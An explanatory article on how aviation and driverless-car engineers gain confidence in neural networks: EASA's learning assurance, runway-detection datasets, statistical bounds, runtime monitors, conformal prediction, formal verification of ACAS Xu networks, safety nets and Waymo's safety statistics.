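Engineers can't trace each requirement for a learned component to a line of code. EASA's substitute is learning assurance, the set of actions that should give enough confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. It came out of two studies with Daedalean. The 2020 study used landing guidance as its example, and EASA described it as a first major step towards defining the process. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the follow-up, which ran until May 2021 and used a camera system for spotting other aircraft.

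Engineers usually draw the conventional process as a V, with requirements down the left side and checks up the right. EASA and Daedalean turned the V into a W by adding steps in the middle for data and training. Balduzzi and colleagues then worked through the steps of the W for the landing system.

The first step was to define the operating domain. EASA wants one description for the whole system and a more detailed one for the learned component. "Daylight and good visibility" might be enough for the system, but the network that measures the runway's outline also needs limits on brightness, contrast and sharpness. The network must work at distances from 0.3 to 2 nautical miles and approach angles from 2.5° to 8°. Software can check each picture against limits like these.

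The next step is to derive requirements for the data. The engineers listed the conditions that can vary, including the aircraft's position and tilt, the height of the sun, the season, the weather, the size of the runway and the land around it. The data should cover these conditions in roughly the proportions the aircraft will meet.

Collecting the data took flights to 14 airports in Europe and the United States. People labelled more than 200,000 real pictures at about 20 seconds each, or some 1,100 hours of work. The team added over 30,000 simulated pictures, and altered copies, such as brightened ones, brought the training set to about 100 million examples. The copies help with training, but they don't add new runways or weather.

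Engineers then have to show that the data cover the domain. One method is to divide each parameter's range into equal intervals and count how many combinations of intervals contain at least one picture. With six parameters for position and angle, and ten intervals each, there are a million combinations, so 200,000 pictures could fill at most a fifth of them. Balduzzi and colleagues found too few pictures in poor weather, and none with desert surroundings or runways wider than 50 metres. The data also included few steep approaches from far to one side, because these are dangerous to fly. They concluded that the data were not complete enough, which they had expected for a project of this size.

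For the outline, the team trained four copies of the network from different random starting points. Each copy estimates the six numbers and the uncertainty of its estimates. If the four sets of estimates differ widely, the picture is probably unlike those in the training data.

Engineers should then evaluate the trained network on an independent test set. Balduzzi and colleagues did not do this, because the system was still being designed and collecting a test set would have taken too much time and money. They instead used validation sets of about 2,000 pictures each. One was a random sample of real pictures, some taken a fraction of a second before or after a training picture, so good results on it were almost certain. Another contained only runways absent from the training data, which is a much better test. But engineers use validation sets to make choices during development, so neither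 gives an unbiased measurement of the final network's performance.

After testing, engineers move the network to the aircraft's computer and measure its performance again, since different hardware or coarser rounding can change its outputs. A separate check confirms that they used the data properly throughout, and monitoring continues in service.

In March 2021 the system flew 18 approaches in Florida. It worked well overall, but it temporarily lost the runway on two approaches of the first flight. On the second flight it gave slightly wrong guidance because the runway database contained an error. If the runway width in the database is 10% too large, the calculated distance is also 10% too large, however accurately the network outlines the runway. The monitors that should have warned the crew did not exist yet.

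EASA sets objectives for these steps but doesn't prescribe how to meet them. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, found so little guidance on defining the two operating domains that they wrote their own procedure.

### Marking each runway once

Daedalean didn't publish its pictures or its networks. Ducoffe and colleagues, from Airbus and French research organisations, built the LARD data set so that anyone could work on the problem. A person records the latitude, longitude and height of a runway's four corners only once. Google Earth Studio then uses satellite imagery to generate views of the runway from hundreds of points along an approach. The software sets the virtual camera's position, so it can calculate where the corners appear in every picture.

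The training set has 14,433 of these synthetic pictures, but they show only 32 runways. The test set has 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 other runways and 103 hand-labelled frames from real landing videos. Even a perfect score on those 103 frames, treated as independent trials, would rule out only error rates above about 3%.

LARD's main task is limited to clear daylight, one runway and an unobstructed view, which excludes night, fog and rain. The training data don't match even this stated domain very well. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked 12,212 of the training images against LARD's own limits on the aircraft's position and angle, and only 64% were within them.

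*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection to about 110,000 pictures of 260 airports from five image sources. Most of these airports have several runways, as do the airports that handle 80% of commercial traffic. A runway's position differs slightly between sources, and an error of a few metres at one corner makes the label useless. The team therefore labelled the stripes at the runway's end by hand in 500 pictures and trained a network to find the corners in the rest. The automatic labels now depend partly on a learned model, which also needs checking.

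When several runways are in view, a network should report only those in its operating domain, meaning those the aircraft is lined up with to within 3° on either side. A network trained only on such runways also detected 56% of those just outside the limits, so defining a sharp boundary and training on runways inside it evidently doesn't ensure that a network learns it. Adding these borderline runways to the training data raised their detection rate to 95%, but the score for runways inside the limits fell from 0.70 to 0.63 because the extra detections count as mistakes.

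Bougacha and colleagues still left out night and bad weather, partly because some of their image sources can't simulate them. They also found that a network trained on one flight simulator did poorly on images from the other sources, much as networks trained on satellite renders did poorly on photographs.

### What 18,400 labelled pictures can show

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how far a network's error rate on new pictures can differ from the rate measured on a sample. The simplest case is a finished network and n labelled pictures that played no part in building it. If the pictures are independent and come from the same conditions as those in use, Hoeffding's inequality gives

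P( |measured error − true error| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence the right-hand side must be 0.05, so

n = ln(40) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.01, a margin of one percentage point, n is 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400 pictures. If the network gets 3% of these pictures wrong, the engineers can claim a true error rate between 2% and 4%. Labelling the pictures at 20 seconds each takes about 100 hours.

The inequality holds for any error rate, so it requires more pictures than necessary when errors are rare. For a network with no errors on 18,400 pictures, the 3/p rule supports a much stronger claim of fewer than one error in 6,100. But for a rate of one in a billion, the rule requires 3 billion pictures, which would take 1,900 years to label without a break. The comparison with the aviation target is only rough, because that target is per hour of flight, not per picture.

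The network also has to be fixed before the test. If engineers used the training pictures as the sample, the bound would have to hold at once for every network that training could have chosen. With k candidates, ln(40) becomes ln(40k). Each of Daedalean's four outline networks has about 2.25 million adjustable numbers. If each number takes up 32 bits, there are 2^72,000,000 possible networks, and the formula requires about 250 billion pictures. More refined bounds exist, but this shows why EASA's process needs separate test data.

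Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Dario and colleagues trained a small network on LARD, and it erred on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test pictures. If the pictures were independent, the margin of error would be 2.9 percentage points. But pictures of the same runway look much alike, and Dario and colleagues kept all the pictures of each runway together when dividing their data. Counting the 79 runways, rather than the pictures, as independent trials widens the margin to 15 points, so the true error rate could be from about 5% to 35%.

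### Combining many frames

The Kalman filter combines many pictures, so an error in one need not endanger the aircraft. But consecutive pictures are usually very similar, so errors can persist. Suppose the network is badly wrong on 1% of pictures and the guidance fails only if five in a row are wrong. If 90% of errors carry over to the next picture, the chance that any given five consecutive pictures are all wrong is 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about one in 150. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion.

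Averaging small errors has the same limitation. If each estimate is typically off by σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the average of n estimates is typically off by

σ × √( (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n )

With σ = 10 metres and 25 frames, the error is 2 metres when ρ = 0 and 7.2 metres when ρ = 0.5. More frames would hardly help in the second case, because the error never falls below 7.1 metres. Low sun or an unusual runway marking can affect every frame of an approach, and a wrong runway width in the database affects all of them. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore measured how long errors persist from frame to frame.

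A filter also needs an accurate measure of each estimate's uncertainty. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) points out that if a network understates its uncertainty, the filter gives bad camera estimates too much weight. Suppose the filter's own prediction has a typical error of 10 metres and the camera's estimate has a typical error of 20. The filter should move a fifth of the way from its prediction towards the camera's estimate. If the network gives its uncertainty as 5 metres, the filter moves four fifths of the way. A 50-metre camera error then shifts the result by 40 metres instead of 10.

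### Explanations for engineers and for crews

EASA separates two kinds of explainability in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), the second issue of its concept paper on AI. It treats explanations used during development or after an operation as part of assurance. Explanations given during operation come under human factors because they are for the people using the system.

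Engineers have time to study saliency maps, which show how much each part of a picture affects a network's outputs. Balduzzi and colleagues made these maps for whole approaches by blurring one square of a runway picture at a time and measuring how much the outputs changed. If blurring a nearby road changed the estimated edge of the runway, an engineer would suspect that the network had learned a shortcut and could collect pictures without roads. The maps record how the network responded to changes in the picture, but they don't show whether its output was right, and blurring may produce pictures unlike any in the training data.

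A pilot a minute from landing needs to know which runway the system has selected, how far the aircraft is from the correct path and whether the guidance is valid, and a saliency map is little help with these. Daedalean's system shows the crew a small picture of the object it has identified, so they can reject it if the system has mistaken a road for a runway. The picture would not reveal a 10% error in distance, because it would still show the correct runway.

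Wrong guidance without a warning counts as "major" for a piloted aircraft because the crew is expected to notice and correct it. But in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, EASA (2026) warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. Eighteen test approaches with researchers present can't show how reliably a tired pilot flying alone would notice a plausible mistake.

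### Monitors that reject pictures

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors with their runway network. One uses position and attitude sensors to check whether the aircraft is inside the operating domain. Another looks for unfamiliar inputs (out-of-distribution detection) by measuring each picture's brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges. It rejects the picture if any of these is extreme compared with the training data.

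The last monitor uses numbers from inside the network. During preparation, the software records these numbers for correct detections, sorts them into groups and stores the range for each group. In use, it rejects a detection whose numbers fall outside the ranges of every group. An engineer can see which number was out of range, but usually does not know what that number means.

The table gives the results for every 1,000 test pictures, with the last column calculated from the others.

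| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar pictures | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Numbers inside the network | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 408 of every 1,000 pictures. Rejecting 408 at random would have caught about 82 errors. The pictures the monitors accepted were only slightly more reliable than the full set.

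The comparison is slightly unfair to the operating-domain monitor, because that monitor is supposed to reject pictures from outside the domain even when the network gets them right. Dario and colleagues also chose simple monitors to illustrate the method, and they counted a detection as wrong unless its box closely matched the true one. They agree that monitors that reject so many good pictures aren't ready for safety-critical use.

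They then damaged the pictures artificially. In the strongest fog, the network got 29% of pictures wrong, while the monitor for unfamiliar pictures rejected 95% of all pictures. With a moderate frosted-glass effect, the network got 39% wrong, but the monitor rejected only 19% and caught less than a sixth of the errors, so the unfamiliar pictures are clearly not the same set as the pictures the network gets wrong.

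*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) uses geometry to check the runway corners that a neural network finds in a camera image, adapting a method that satellite-navigation receivers use to detect a faulty signal. The four corners give eight measurements, two each, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. If the network misplaces one corner, usually no position and orientation fit all eight measurements within their predicted uncertainty, and the software can reject the result. The check wouldn't catch an error that moves all the corners consistently, as may happen if the network marks the corners of a parallel taxiway instead.

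### A margin around the runway

Conformal prediction uses a network's past errors to add a safety margin to its output. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to two runway detectors.

In a simple version, engineers take 999 labelled pictures that the network has not trained on and measure how many pixels each predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the whole runway. They sort the 999 results from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, they take the 950th, because 0.95 × (999 + 1) = 950. If that result is 12 pixels, the software enlarges every new box by 12 pixels on every side, and the enlarged box will contain the whole runway at least 95% of the time.

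The method needs no access to the network's internal workings and no assumption about how its errors are distributed. Zouzou and colleagues conclude that it can make runway detection more reliable by measuring uncertainty in a statistically sound way. But the guarantee assumes that the labelled pictures and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If engineers calibrate the method on pictures from clear days and the aircraft lands in haze, the guarantee no longer applies.

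Even when the assumption holds, 95% is an average over all conditions. If 4% of approaches were in haze and the box missed part of the runway in all of them, the overall figure could still be above 95%. A wider margin also doesn't help when the network fails to detect the runway, because there is no box to enlarge.

The number of labelled pictures also limits how strong the guarantee can be. With n calibration pictures, the lowest failure rate the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). With 999 pictures that is one in 1,000, and guaranteeing one in a billion would require about a billion labelled pictures.

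### Testing the monitor

To measure how many of the network's mistakes a monitor catches, engineers need labelled examples of those mistakes. Dario and colleagues had about 450 because their network was often wrong, but a better network would produce fewer. By the 3/p rule, a monitor has to catch all of 300 independent errors to show that it misses fewer than one in 100. If the network is wrong on one picture in 10,000, engineers would need about 3 million labelled pictures to find those 300 errors.

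Together, the network and monitor would let through about one error in a million pictures, fewer than the network alone. This approach takes less work than testing for such a low rate directly only if the engineers can find mistakes without labelling every picture. They could use artificial fog or blur to produce more failures, but the results would then apply only to the kinds of image damage they had thought of.

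Balduzzi and colleagues point out that examples for testing a detector of unfamiliar inputs take less work to prepare, because nobody has to label them in detail. A picture without a runway is obviously unsuitable for a network that measures runways. Such pictures make it easy to test whether the detector recognises unsuitable inputs, but they don't show how often it catches the network's mistakes on pictures that look normal.

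Some monitors avoid the problem because engineers can prove what they will detect. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned obstacle detector for driverless cars with a conventional one that uses laser measurements. Under stated conditions, the conventional detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. If the learned detector misses such an obstacle, the conventional one can override it.

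A runway has no height to detect, so this method doesn't work for runways. An aircraft can compare the camera's result with satellite navigation, and one of the monitors that Balduzzi and colleagues propose does something similar. But if the landing may continue only when the two agree, it again depends on satellite navigation, and avoiding that dependence was one of the reasons for using a camera.

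### The rules in 2026

Under EASA's classification, Level 1 AI assists people, Level 2 AI works with them under their oversight, and Level 3 AI covers advanced automation with little or no human involvement during operation. By these definitions, landing guidance for a pilot would be Level 1, and a fully autonomous landing would probably be Level 3.

The concept papers are guidance, not binding rules, but EASA wrote in its *AI Roadmap 2.0* that it was already applying them to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for an individual product that the general rules don't cover. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues wrote that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems. They expected an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to first appear that year.

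EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. It covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September. A further proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation.

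In June 2026 EASA also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to Level 3 and to further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026, *EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment*).

A company therefore has a clearer route to approval for a camera landing system if it offers the system as help for a pilot. The first proposal covers that use, and the network doesn't have to meet a target of one failure in a billion hours when a pilot can see the runway. An autonomous version would need that kind of reliability from the whole system, and the guidance for it is still a draft.

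## Collision-avoidance networks for aircraft

Networks trained to keep two aircraft apart have practically unlimited labelled data, because engineers can calculate the right advice for each situation in advance. A camera landing system, by contrast, depends on people to label its pictures. Each collision-avoidance situation takes only seven numbers to describe, and the networks are small enough for mathematical proofs about their behaviour.

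Large airliners must carry a system that warns of nearby aircraft. Its planned successor, ACAS X, has a version for drones called ACAS Xu, which outputs one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed, and the other four are turns to the left or right at 1.5° per second (weak) or 3° per second (strong). The seven inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

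### Filling the table

Engineers start with a model of encounters, which gives the probability of each way a situation might develop after each piece of advice. They also set costs, very high for a near collision and low for an unnecessary turn. A computer then works backwards from the end of the encounter:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost of advice a in situation s, P is the model's probability that situation s′ comes next, and the minimum is the cost from s′ onward if the best advice follows. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. Suppose a near collision has a cost of 10,000 and a turn has a cost of 1. If flying straight on leads to a near collision one time in 1,000, its average cost is 10, so a turn that removes the risk is better. If the chance is one in 100,000, the average cost is only 0.1, so flying straight on is better.

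According to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers had thinned it out by a factor of 180, it held five scores for each of 120 million situations and took up over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian and his colleagues therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores, using every entry in the table as a labelled example.

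The first large network, trained with an ordinary measure of error, matched the table's turning advice only 72–74% of the time, because the best and second-best scores are often close together. Penalising errors more heavily if they pushed the best advice towards losing its top rank raised the figure to 90–94%. In millions of simulated encounters with noisy sensors, the network did better than the thinned table on most measures, partly because it smooths out the jumps between the table's entries.

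A later version has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 nodes each and outputs five scores. Each has 13,305 parameters, and all 45 together take up about 2.4 megabytes.

### A property as a formula

A network can match the table at every entry and still be wrong between entries. Tests of earlier collision-avoidance systems simulated 1.5 million encounters, but by the 3/p rule, even no failures in that many encounters would only rule out failure rates above one in 500,000.

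Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove properties for every input in a stated range. One of their ten properties is that if the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network never outputs "clear of conflict". As a formula:

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

⇒ y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right)

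The distance ρ is in feet and the speeds are in feet per second. The intruder's direction θ and heading ψ are in radians, so ψ = 3.14 means the intruder is flying in the opposite direction to the drone. The y's are the network's five scores.

### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

Each node adds up its weighted inputs to get a number b and passes on f = max(0, b), an operation called a ReLU. If the computer knew for all 300 nodes whether b was positive, the network would reduce to linear equations. The simplex method, a standard technique, could then determine whether any input breaks the property. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying most of them:

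1. It turns the property round and looks for an input in the range for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.
2. It treats b and f as separate variables at every node and ignores the rule f = max(0, b) for the moment.
3. It uses simplex steps to find values that satisfy all the linear equations and limits.
4. It picks a node that breaks the ReLU rule and corrects b or f. This can upset the equations or limits, in which case it goes back to step 3.
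5. If a node has needed five corrections, it splits the problem in two. In one half b is at least 0 and f = b, and in the other b is at most 0 and f = 0.
6. Throughout, it narrows the possible range of each variable, which often shows that a node can only be in one of the two states and needs no split.

If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, those values are a counterexample to the property. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the property holds for every input in the range.

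Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x and two nodes. The nodes have inputs b₁ = x and b₂ = −x and outputs f₁ and f₂, which add up to the network's output y. The program searches for an x between 0 and 1 for which y is at least 0.5. All values start at zero. The program raises y to 0.5, which forces f₁ up to 0.5. Because b₁ no longer matches f₁, the program sets b₁ to 0.5 too, which makes x = 0.5 and b₂ = −0.5. An output of 0 is still correct for f₂, so the search ends at x = 0.5 without any splits.

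Now suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and we want to know whether y can be at least 1.5. The ranges alone don't rule this out, because f₁ and f₂ could each be as high as 1. So the program splits the first node into two cases. If b₁ is at least 0, then b₂ is at most 0, so f₂ is 0 and y can't exceed 1. If b₁ is at most 0, then f₁ is 0 and again y can't exceed 1. These two cases cover all the infinitely many values of x in the range, so y can't reach 1.5. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the nodes was often enough to settle all the others.

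### What held and what failed

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
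| Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The other four properties concerned one network each, and Reluplex proved them in 5 to 50 hours apiece.

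The last counterexample listed was a real mistake, because the network's output differed from the table of advice. Katz and colleagues said that retraining would correct it. The 35 counterexamples to the second property were acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The property itself was wrong, which shows that engineers can write a wrong specification even for a system with five inputs.

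For the properties that held, the proof does the job that reading the code does in ordinary software. Nobody can explain what the 37th node in the fourth layer contributes, but an engineer knows what all 42 networks will never output in the head-on case, including for inputs that nobody has tried. (Reluplex used rounded arithmetic. Katz and colleagues checked the accumulated error regularly, but they did not claim a strict guarantee.)

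### From the network to the aircraft

The head-on property covers about one part in 40 million of all possible inputs, a figure we get by multiplying together the share of each of the five input ranges that it allows. The proof does not rule out serious failures by the networks on the other inputs.

It also doesn't show that the drone will escape. Two aircraft approaching at a combined 1,940 feet per second cover 1,800 feet in 0.93 seconds. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone only about 22 feet to the side. Katz and colleagues did not determine whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions. Other researchers have since proved this kind of property for simplified versions of the system, but any such proof needs assumptions about how both aircraft will move.

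The encounter model contains similar assumptions. If real intruders turn more sharply than the model allows, the table may contain bad advice, and a network that reproduces the table perfectly will output the same bad advice.

Even when the networks satisfy the property, sensor errors can lead the system to give the advice that the property is meant to rule out. Because measurements are uncertain, ACAS Xu scores each piece of advice in several possible situations, averages the scores weighted by how likely each situation is, and chooses the advice with the lowest average. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to be slightly left or slightly right of straight ahead. If it is on the left, "turn right" scores 1, "turn left" 10 and "clear of conflict" 2. If it is on the right, the two turns swap scores. "Clear of conflict" is not the best advice in either situation, so the property holds. But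 its average score is 2, while each turn averages 5.5, so the system would output "clear of conflict". These scores are invented, and the real networks may never behave like this, but engineers would need a separate proof about the averages to rule it out.

### Pixels have no such formula

The ACAS Xu properties can be written down because each input has a meaning of its own. For example, a distance of 1,500 feet is close whatever the other inputs are. In a camera image, the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, and nobody can write a formula over pixels for "there is a pedestrian in this image". Such a formula could itself detect pedestrians, so there would be little need for the network.

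Researchers therefore usually prove something weaker, called local robustness. They take a picture x₀ and show that the network's answer stays the same for every picture x with

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

where ε is typically a few brightness levels out of 255. The proof covers a vast number of pictures, but they all look almost identical to x₀. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by more than ε, and the proof no longer applies. Somebody also has to label x₀, since otherwise the proof may only show that the network is consistently wrong.

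Within these limits, verification has become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 programs that competed in July 2026. Three of them solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours per network for the first property in the table above. On the 45 problems that appear to match that property, a program called PyRAT took one to three seconds each, though on faster hardware.

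The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. These are some of its results:

| Network | Inputs | Adjustable numbers | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Large photo classifier (VGG-16) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small-photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
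| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a problem is. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only one pixel, while the people who set the CIFAR-100 and transformer problems removed the easy ones. All 36 traffic-sign results are counterexamples, so no program proved a traffic-sign network robust.

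Engineers can train networks to make proofs about them easier, but this lowers their accuracy. One photo classifier trained this way, for changes of up to 8 brightness levels, classified 57% of test pictures correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the classifier stayed correct under all such changes for only 35% of test pictures.

The competition also includes a way to express something closer to "there is a car 20 metres ahead". Its designers attached an image generator to the front of a network that estimates distance. The generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The property to be proved is that the estimated distance stays close to the requested one. α,β-CROWN proved this in 8 of the 21 problems and found counterexamples in 12. Such a proof covers only pictures the generator can produce,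 and much can change between artificial pictures and photographs, as the satellite networks showed.

The verification programs need checking too. Eight of the 13, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. The winner did so once. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every program to supply a proof that can be checked separately.

### Safety nets

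Engineers can let the network answer only where they have already checked its answer, instead of proving selected properties. This is the idea behind safety nets. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) tested them in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* on two simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems, one that advises on turns and one that advises on climbs and descents.

A computer runs the network on every situation in the original table and compares its best advice with the table's. Where they differ, the computer adds the situation and the table's advice to a list of exceptions. In use, the software rounds the measurements to the nearest situation in the table. If that situation is on the list, the software uses the stored advice, and otherwise it uses the network's. Because the list is complete, the software doesn't have to recognise bad outputs as they happen, as a runtime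 monitor does. A less accurate network is therefore just as safe, although it needs a longer list.

The method fits EASA's process well. EASA asks for a generalisation bound, which is zero here because the software gives the network only inputs that engineers have tested.

Christensen and colleagues' networks were right in 99.65% of situations for turns and 97.77% for climbs and descents. With their lists, the two systems took up 4.8 and 223 mebibytes (MiB), compared with at least 4,096 MiB for the full ACAS X table. That comparison exaggerates the saving, because the simplified systems have only about 2.2 million and 36 million situations. The safety nets output only the best advice and no scores, so plain tables could store each answer in one byte and take up about 2 and 35 MiB, less than the safety nets. A more compact list would reduce the larger system to an estimated 20 MiB, but a plain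 table could be packed more tightly too. Christensen and colleagues warn that their sizes are not estimates for a real product, which would have over a billion situations in each part of the drone version. It is not yet known whether the network saves space at that scale.

The guarantee also holds only for the situations in the table. In the turning system, directions come in steps of 9°, so an intruder 4° to one side counts as straight ahead. The system also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, whereas the official standard covers speeds up to about 1,000. Work on an earlier safety net proved agreement across whole regions between table entries, but only for one pair of speeds and for aircraft with no vertical separation left.

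A safety net requires a complete and correct table of answers for a finite set of inputs. When engineers have such a table, the network only compresses it, and other compression methods are viable alternatives. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) uses binary decision diagrams, which store the table as a branching series of yes-or-no tests.

No such table can exist for a camera. Even at 32 × 32 pixels, a resolution far too low for driving, there are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible greyscale images, and someone would have to decide which of them show a pedestrian.

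## Waymo's driverless cars

Nobody can list the right answer for every camera image, so the networks in a driverless car have to learn from recorded driving. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a lot of it. By its own count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But very few of those miles include the kind of event that kills people, and the cars can't label some of the most important scenes themselves.

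### Answers that arrive three seconds later

Predictions of where a pedestrian will walk need no human labeller, because the car's cameras record where the pedestrian is three seconds later. Software can pair each prediction with the outcome for every pedestrian the fleet passes. The same method works for the paths of other cars, and a laser sensor can supply the distances needed to train a network to estimate distance from pictures. However, a pedestrian may have stopped because the robotaxi was coming, so the recording doesn't show what the same person would have done in front of a faster car.

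Waiting three seconds doesn't settle whether a lane is closed. An empty lane may be closed or just quiet, and a driver who enters it may have made a mistake. A person usually has to judge from what the cones, signs and flashing arrows mean together, and sometimes from what a worker means by a wave. Unusual objects pose a similar problem. A mattress and a flattened cardboard box can look much alike from a distance, and their behaviour over the next three seconds doesn't distinguish them.

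Engineers also have to find these scenes. If the fleet meets a certain object once in a million miles, at an average of 15 miles per hour and ten pictures a second, a single camera takes about 2.4 billion pictures between sightings. People took 20 seconds to label each of Daedalean's runway pictures, and at that rate labelling them all would take about 1,500 years of continuous work. Engineers therefore have to search the recordings with software, for example by looking for moments when a car braked hard. That search would miss a car that drove into a closed lane without braking hard.

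Waymo's recalls show some of the scenes that cause its cars trouble. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which Waymo can often repair by sending new software to the cars. Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), because its cars had stopped for a school bus but driven on before it finished signalling. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* followed an incident in April 2026 in which an empty robotaxi came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The cars could slow down for such a flood, but would not necessarily stop.

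### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as people. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The probability R of driving one mile without a death is therefore 1 − 0.0000000109, and for a confidence level C of 95% the distance is

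n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

This calculation uses the 3/p rule again, with each mile counted as a trial. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance.

The fleet must also drive the 275 million miles without a single death. Even cars five times as safe as people would have about a 45% chance of at least one death over that distance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated that a fleet 20% safer than people must drive 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars, to have an 80% chance of proving that it is safer. Reported injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison for injuries takes only 161 million miles.

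Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million, but that doesn't mean its cars have passed the test. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths because it considers its mileage too small to draw conclusions about them. The miles also come from cars already in public service, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could show before releasing the cars, and concluded that test drives alone would never be enough.

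### Comparing robotaxis with people

Injuries, by contrast, are numerous enough for a meaningful comparison. The table gives crash numbers calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The last column allows for chance variation in Waymo's count, but not for any uncertainty in the human figure.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
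|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

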